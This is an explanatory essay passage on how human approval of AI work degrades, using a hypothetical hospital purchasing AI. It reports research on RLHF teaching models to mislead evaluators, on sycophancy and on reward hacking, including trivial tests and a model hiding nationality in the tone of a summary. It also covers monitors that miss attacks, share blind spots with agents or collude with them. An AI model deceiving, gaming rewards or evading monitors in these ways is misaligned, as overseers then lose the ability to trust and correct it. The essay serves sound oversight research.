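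The effect is worse if the polished drafts are also the wrong ones. Suppose a ward asks for sixty boxes of gloves and the AI writes one of two drafts, each half the time. The correct draft orders sixty boxes and explains nothing. The wrong draft orders sixty cases and adds a fluent paragraph about rising demand. Let the reward be a draft's chance of approval, and let β be 4. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of the correct draft by e^(4 × the difference between the two approval rates):

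| Officer | Approves correct, plain draft | Approves wrong, polished draft | Correct drafts after one round | Correct drafts after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the drafts | 95% | 40% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Skims the drafts | 80% | 95% | 35% | 5% |

The officer who skims does more damage than the one who approves everything. She favours the polished but wrong draft by only 15 percentage points, but after five rounds of training the AI writes it 95% of the time. Even if the AI had written that draft only 1% of the time at the start, five rounds would raise the rate to 17%.

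Approving everything can still teach an AI to submit more. Suppose the AI can ask the ward a question instead of drafting an order, but only approved orders earn a reward. An officer who approves every draft then teaches it to stop asking. Under Cursor's example reward, a programmer who accepted every suggestion would teach Tab to always show one.

### More convincing but no more correct

Language-model developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a *reward model* to predict people's judgments and then use its predictions as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

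The study used two small models, both now long outdated. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run their own tests.

After the training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, although the models were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' detection rate, measured on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, fell sharply:

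| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so they weren't putting in less effort. But those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the question task, the trained model was better at inventing evidence that people believed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

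In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the question task. The reward model never received the passage, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The answering model received an extract so short that it lacked the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the question task with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy was 72%, up from 49%, and no longer fell as the reward rose. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not explain all of the original result. They didn't repeat the programming task or use human evaluators.

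The flaws make the experiment weak evidence about well-run RLHF, which usually gives the models the information they need. The experiment is more informative about approval given without checking, because a reward model that hasn't seen the passage is like an officer who approves orders without opening the stock records. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, though they think the original study exaggerated its effect.

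Human approval may not be the main source of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved stage of several openly documented training processes. Most of it seems to arise before training on approvals, when models learn from general text and example answers. This fits the formula, since training on approvals can only amplify behaviour that the earlier model already shows. But it also means that better approvals may remove only a small part of the problem.

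### Ratings before the consequences

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

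In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

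In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds. But ratings were well below average when people showed signs of having actually acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, and these people often expressed regret. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

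The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated different replies. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that developers use in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the reply it scored highest from up to 32 options didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering. Users' high ratings therefore needn't lead to equally high rewards in training, but this preference model didn't discourage disempowering replies either.

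The purchasing officer also judges the AI's choice before she can see the consequences. She approves the gloves on Monday, and on Thursday the nurses find that the gloves tear. Unless someone reports this to the AI's developer, the training data will contain only her approval.

### How tired approvals return

Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak review and training can reinforce each other. A tired overseer accepts an explanation because it is fluent. If the developer treats her approval as evidence of success, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Those make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is worse. Overseers losing their skills would add to the problem. All of this can happen without the developer wanting it, as long as approval no longer depends on careful scrutiny.

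This is an argument about incentives, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report an experiment in which the whole loop occurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines one link in the loop. It treats changes in the rater's state as a source of bias that a reward model can learn and training can amplify, and it proposes an audit to detect those changes.

Training can also make a careful officer's review less useful. Suppose five of the week's eight bad orders have the wrong quantity, which she always catches, and three are for latex gloves for allergic patients, which she always misses. Training on her decisions might eliminate the wrong quantities, which she was already catching, but not the latex orders. Three bad orders would still get through each week, and her detection rate would fall from about 63% to zero.

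### Approving one step at a time

Training on later results doesn't depend on the officer's taste, but in jobs that take several steps, an AI can learn to use the early steps to make a later check easier to pass. This can happen because ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for the rewards that follow.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary training, the system learns to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

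rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's approval, Aᵢ, and maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ.

The overseer approves each step based on how useful they expect it to be, and the approval must not depend on what happens next. The AI can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

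In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success. The MONA-trained model earned less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by tests it hadn't seen.

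If the purchasing AI wrote the officer's checklist as well as the orders, ordinary training could reward it for leaving delivery records off the checklist. Under MONA, its reward for the checklist would depend only on how good the checklist looked to the overseer.

The method therefore depends on the overseer's judgment. If she approves every step, Aᵢ is constant and gives the AI no guidance about the future. If she prefers polished explanations, training rewards polish directly, and MONA doesn't prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't fix sycophancy or other cheating that takes only one step.

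Later results cannot replace her judgment either. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the application from that summary. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of the summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model being trained learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, because the copy then made decisions that scored better.

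A trained model can't yet easily replace the overseer either. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a simple game in which an AI should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with ideal approval led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approver, Heath also saw no cheating, but the AI behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were far shorter than the original ones and probably too short for the AI to learn the task.

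MONA can also reduce performance, because an AI system trained with it won't learn useful strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Approvals that never reach training

The hospital group's approvals may never enter the AI's training. Jackson and colleagues call Tab's frequent training on users' decisions unusual and say most other providers use fixed datasets or paid labellers. Coding models, even Composer, learn mainly in simulated programming environments, according to the account of Composer's training. OpenAI's rewards also depend on whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its written rules. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often generate training examples from such rules, though human feedback remains central.

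These sources can correct some of the officer's mistakes. A specialist grader could spend an hour on an order she has six minutes to review, and an AI critic could check the stock records for every draft. But a critic trained on people's judgments may also favor polished work, as they do, and a test rewards only what it measures. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that replacing human feedback with AI feedback leaves people less able to correct the system.

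The group can make the same mistake without any training. A manager might try two versions of the AI for a month each and keep the one with the higher approval rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs also amplifies whatever traits go with a high score. Choosing between versions works in much the same way. If the officer skims, she approves 80% of the plain, correct drafts and 95% of the polished, wrong ones, so the manager will keep the version that orders sixty cases.

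## Restoring the review or declaring the delegation

A hospital group that finds its purchasing officer approving nearly everything can respond in two ways. It can redesign the work so that her approval again depends on what is in each order, or it can acknowledge that the AI is doing the buying and apply the controls it would apply to a human buyer. Telling her to be more careful does neither, because she would still have 100 hours of reviewing to do in a 30-hour week.

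### Fewer decisions and a sorted queue

The group could ask the officer to approve rules instead of orders. Once a quarter, she might choose the suppliers for each product and cap any firm's share of the business at 60%. A simple program would hold back orders that broke those rules. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so she may judge a supplier list more critically than a single order for gloves. The cap would also stop the slow drift towards a single glove firm, which checks of individual orders missed. But a bad rule can spoil hundreds of orders, so she would need to check the first orders placed under each rule.

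She could also sort the remaining orders by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it. Suppose simple rules pick out 100 of the 400 weekly orders as expensive, hard to cancel or dangerous if wrong, and these include six of the week's eight bad orders. Reading them properly would take 25 hours, and at a detection rate of 60% she would stop 3.6 bad orders on average. If she instead spent all 30 hours on 120 orders chosen at random, she would stop 1.4. But if the rules sort no better than chance, the 100 orders would contain only two bad ones and she would stop 1.2. She should spend her last five hours on a random sample of the other 300 to check what the rules miss.

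An AI monitor can also select the cases that people review. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues with AI agents that secretly misbehaved. Sending people only the cases that a monitor had flagged improved detection by about 15% compared with having them review everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Jarmak warns that even this rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions, which could overwhelm the reviewers again.

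### Less reading and more cancers found

The best evidence for sorting by risk comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored the risk of each examination. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas on the images.

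About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the cut in radiologists' reading at 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the detection rates:

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
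|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the next two years, between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The improvement in the detection rate was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The 12% drop in cancers between screenings could easily be due to chance, but the trial ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit.

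The detection rate may slightly overstate the AI's benefit. With its help, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced in that time. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

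It still shows that people can read much less without missing more if the sorting is good. The purchasing office differs from the trial, though. The screening AI hadn't made the mammograms, whereas an AI that overlooked a latex allergy while drafting an order might also rate that order as low-risk. The trial cut second readings, but a radiologist still read every examination, so it did not test skipping human review entirely. And because the AI both sorted and marked the images, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the sorting.

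Open-ended work is harder still. Anyone reading a screening mammogram has the same question to answer each time, and follow-up eventually provides most of the answers. The developers of the screening AI could train and test it on more than 200,000 past examinations. A business plan can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and there may be no comparable plans to learn from. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one randomised trial of AI help with open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a model now long outdated, scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone.

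### Judging before seeing the answer

Once the officer has fewer orders to judge, she needs information that doesn't come from the AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

One remedy is to have the officer choose a quantity before she sees the AI's draft. Her screen could show the ward's request, stock and recent use, and ask how many boxes she would order. If she has entered sixty boxes, a draft for sixty cases will stand out. Jarmak reports that Buçinca and colleagues tested such "cognitive forcing functions" on 199 people. The functions reduced overreliance on the AI where explanations hadn't, but didn't eliminate it, and people liked the most effective versions least. A manager who judged the new screen by the officer's satisfaction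 might therefore remove it even though it was working.

The question should also be specific. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing faults that produced no error message. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. "How many weeks will the ward's current stock last?" is therefore a better question than "Have you reviewed this order?"

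Rotation may help with fatigue, but probably not much by itself. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved most of the dangerous ones even early in their sessions. Rotating officers between reviewing orders and drafting them by hand looks more useful, because it would keep them familiar with the wards. Slowing people down has a poor record. In earlier research on rare targets, making searchers wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss the targets.

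### Forty planted errors

The group can test whether any of this works by planting errors in the queue. Airport software already inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. American regulators require medical laboratories to test samples whose results the examiners know but the laboratory doesn't. In the purchasing office, an auditor would add bad orders to the queue, and the software would withhold them from suppliers even if the officer approved them.

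Suppose she catches 6 of 40 planted errors. Her measured detection rate is 6/40, or 15%, with a standard error of

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 40) ≈ 5.6 percentage points.

A rough 95% range, about two standard errors either way, is 4% to 26%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 7% to 29%. Measuring the rate to within five points either way would take about 200 planted errors.

Even the small test is informative, because an officer who sent back 5% of orders at random would catch six or more of the 40 only about 1.4% of the time. If this officer sends back 5% of good orders, she is probably still reading something, but her approval lowers the odds that an order is bad by only about a tenth.

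The test also needs good orders, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a trial that used 65 defects planted in scientific code and, as controls, 69 changes without planted defects. Automatic tests and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The reviewer caught 46 of the 47 that reached it, but also rejected 40 of the 69 controls. Most of those objections identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests, but somebody would still have to deal with them.

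Reviewers tend to do better on planted errors than in ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that the threat images projected into X-ray scans sometimes look unrealistic. Planting also raises the error rate. Planting forty errors in one week would raise the share of bad orders from 2% to 11%, while planting four a week for ten weeks would raise it to 3%.

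That side effect can be useful. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added displays with planted targets and told the students afterwards where each one was, the students found more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O, and the improvement for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planting wrong quantities might therefore help the officer spot real ones without helping her notice latex gloves.

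### Three hundred clean orders

Planted errors measure the officer, but not how many real errors reach suppliers. For that, an auditor can investigate a random sample of approved orders. Let p be the share of approved orders that are bad. The chance that a sample of n contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/p.

By the *rule of three*, the auditor must check about 300 approved orders and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad. At 15 minutes each, that takes 75 hours.

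Like any audit that allows no errors, this one often fails a good process. If an officer stops 60% of bad orders, 0.85% of the orders she approves are bad, which meets the 1% standard. But she would pass an audit of 300 approvals only about 8% of the time.

The auditor also has to catch the errors. When Lijo limited an AI reviewer to one lookup per brief, it caught only about a third of the planted errors. If an auditor caught errors at that rate, finding none in 300 orders would show only that the true share of orders with errors was below about 3%.

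A clean audit could mean that the AI made few errors or that the officer caught them, so the group also needs to plant errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person reviewed each piece of work, how serious any defect was and when someone discovered it. Those records would show how many errors the officer stopped and how many the wards found after delivery.

### The fly that stood in for the others

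A correct result can come from a bad method. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists noticed the error only when they reconstructed what the agent had done.

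In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher explained that moving data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one, could shift every label by one video frame and still leave the graph looking plausible.

A purchasing AI could make a similar mistake by copying last month's quantities without checking the stock. Its orders would be right until a ward's needs changed. An officer could catch this only by examining how the AI reached its answer, which can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

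They conclude that effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its work, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a failure does damage. In their view, products tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, without the knowledge people need to decide when to use them. They want developers to let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it, and employers to provide time, training and the authority to stop the system.

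The laboratory's job was to test agents, so its scientists probably checked the work more closely than most users would. The cases show what oversight can require, but not how often ordinary offices fail to provide it. They also suggest that restoring a serious review may cost the hospital group more than it saves by using the AI. If so, the group has a reason to consider delegating openly.

### Writing the goal down

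Declaring the delegation starts with someone signing a written goal for the AI. For example, "draft orders that match requests" might become "keep every ward supplied for two to four weeks at the lowest total cost, including the cost of torn gloves and late deliveries, and give no firm more than 60% of the business in any product". The directors can then argue about what the goal leaves out before the AI pursues it.

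The purchasing software should enforce limits that don't depend on the AI's cooperation. It might let the AI spend up to £20,000 a day with approved suppliers, but block it from signing contracts, changing bank details or editing the stock records that people use to judge it. Someone also has to monitor effects such as shortages and each supplier's share of the business.

The spending limit caps the cost of a fault only if someone can stop the AI quickly. If it takes two days to notice the fault and stop the AI, the AI can place £40,000 of bad orders. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. They also calculate that a team able to review 50 cases a week would need years to clear 5,000 alarms, though reviewers could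 probably work faster in an emergency.

The hospital group should also test whether it can stop its AI. Jarmak built a queue for decisions that AI agents weren't allowed to make, but an audit then found ways to bypass it. Some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, even though the system could still report that approval existed. The group could switch its AI off for one day each quarter and have officers draft the orders by hand, which would also give them practice.

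Finally, the group has to assess the AI as an agent, which takes more than checking a sample of drafts. It could set up a simulated hospital where a supplier stops answering, two stock records conflict, and breaking a rule would solve the problem. The group would then check whether the AI asks for help or works around the rule, and whether it reports what it did. The group should repeat these tests when it changes the model, because the old results came from a different system.

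Jarmak recommends widening an AI's authority one type of action at a time, since hundreds of successful restarts of a service are no evidence that an agent can safely change passwords. A local record alone may never justify some kinds of authority. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one order in 10,000 causes serious harm would take 30,000 orders without such harm, or 75 weeks of the group's purchasing. Jarmak would permanently require human approval for actions whose possible harm exceeds what the record can justify.

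### Claude Code's new default

In August 2026, Anthropic openly moved approval from people to software. New Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began using the automatic check by default, unless the user had chosen another setting. In October, the company announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

As Anthropic described the design, the check is an AI model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving a command. Most edits within a project skip the check because users can review them later. When the check blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

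This arrangement has several elements of a declared delegation. The user states the task, rules limit the agent's actions, and a person steps back in after repeated trouble. But the check evaluates commands before they run, so users still need another way to monitor what happens afterwards. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

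Anthropic also had the check tested on attacks that Apollo Research, the AI safety company where Pistillo and colleagues work, inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate across the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were artificial and deliberately difficult.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from real projects is closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and harm counted as serious if its severity score was 7 or higher. The gap also held at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

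These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 automatic ones. About 6.3 of the manual sessions and 7.2 of the automatic ones would then involve serious harm. Automatic checking would look safer in Anthropic's comparison even though it had let through more harm. This happens if the systems flag automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

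The grading adds uncertainty because a model decided both what counted as serious harm and what the user had asked for. Users also chose their own mode. Even in manual mode, a person may not have seen every command, because about half of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. The comparison gives some support to the claim that automatic checks are safer than approval as people practise it, but it can't show that they are safer than careful review.

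Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In interviews published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto said he verifies each action by hand when working on such systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Both openly delegate most of their work and review the rest themselves. This approach depends on recognising which work is high-stakes before the agent starts.

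### When the checker misses the same things

An AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. If two checkers each catch 60% of bad orders and their mistakes are independent, only 16% of bad orders get past both. If they miss exactly the same orders, 40% get past, and the second checker adds nothing. A hospital's drafting AI and checking AI might both rely on stock records that omit the gloves in the basement, even if different companies built the two AIs.

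Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors can share blind spots with agents or even collude with them. Withholding the agent's explanations makes the checker harder to persuade, but doesn't help when both systems lack a relevant fact. The group could give the checker different records from the agent's, and have a person examine a random sample of the orders it passed. Planted errors help less here, because whoever plants them has to think of the fault first.

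Willison prefers limits that don't rely on an AI's judgment. In March 2026 he objected that AI-based protections can give different results each time, and wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts their access to files and the internet. A fixed limit of £20,000 a day works the same way. It will stop a £50,000 order however persuasive the reason, but let through a £100 order for the wrong gloves.

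People can also share an AI's blind spots, especially if they rely on its summary. The objection therefore supports giving any checker independent information, but doesn't by itself favour the officer.

### Getting used to delegation

Another worry is that declaring the delegation makes it normal. The group introduced review so that an AI wouldn't buy things on its own. Once the directors approve a policy that lets it buy gloves, letting it negotiate contracts may look like a small amendment. Pistillo and colleagues see this pressure in AI companies, where each remaining human step becomes the next bottleneck. They cite figures from Anthropic, where monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week and people review about 50 of them.

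But people can get used to the delegation even when it is hidden. An officer who approves 400 orders without reading them has already made AI purchasing normal, and nobody has set a spending limit or created a way to stop it. Declaring the delegation at least gives the directors a chance to refuse it. Whether they would refuse depends on who bears the consequences, and a manager who has already cut the purchasing staff will find it hard to say no.

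A declaration should therefore lapse after a fixed period unless someone renews it based on audits and incidents, and the group should budget for a return to human purchasing. The group should also be able to reject both restored review and declared delegation for some work. If it lacks the resources to properly review orders for patients with severe allergies, and wouldn't trust an AI to place them alone, its officers should draft those orders themselves. The same applies to rejecting applicants for nursing jobs, where an unread approval may not legally count as a human decision.
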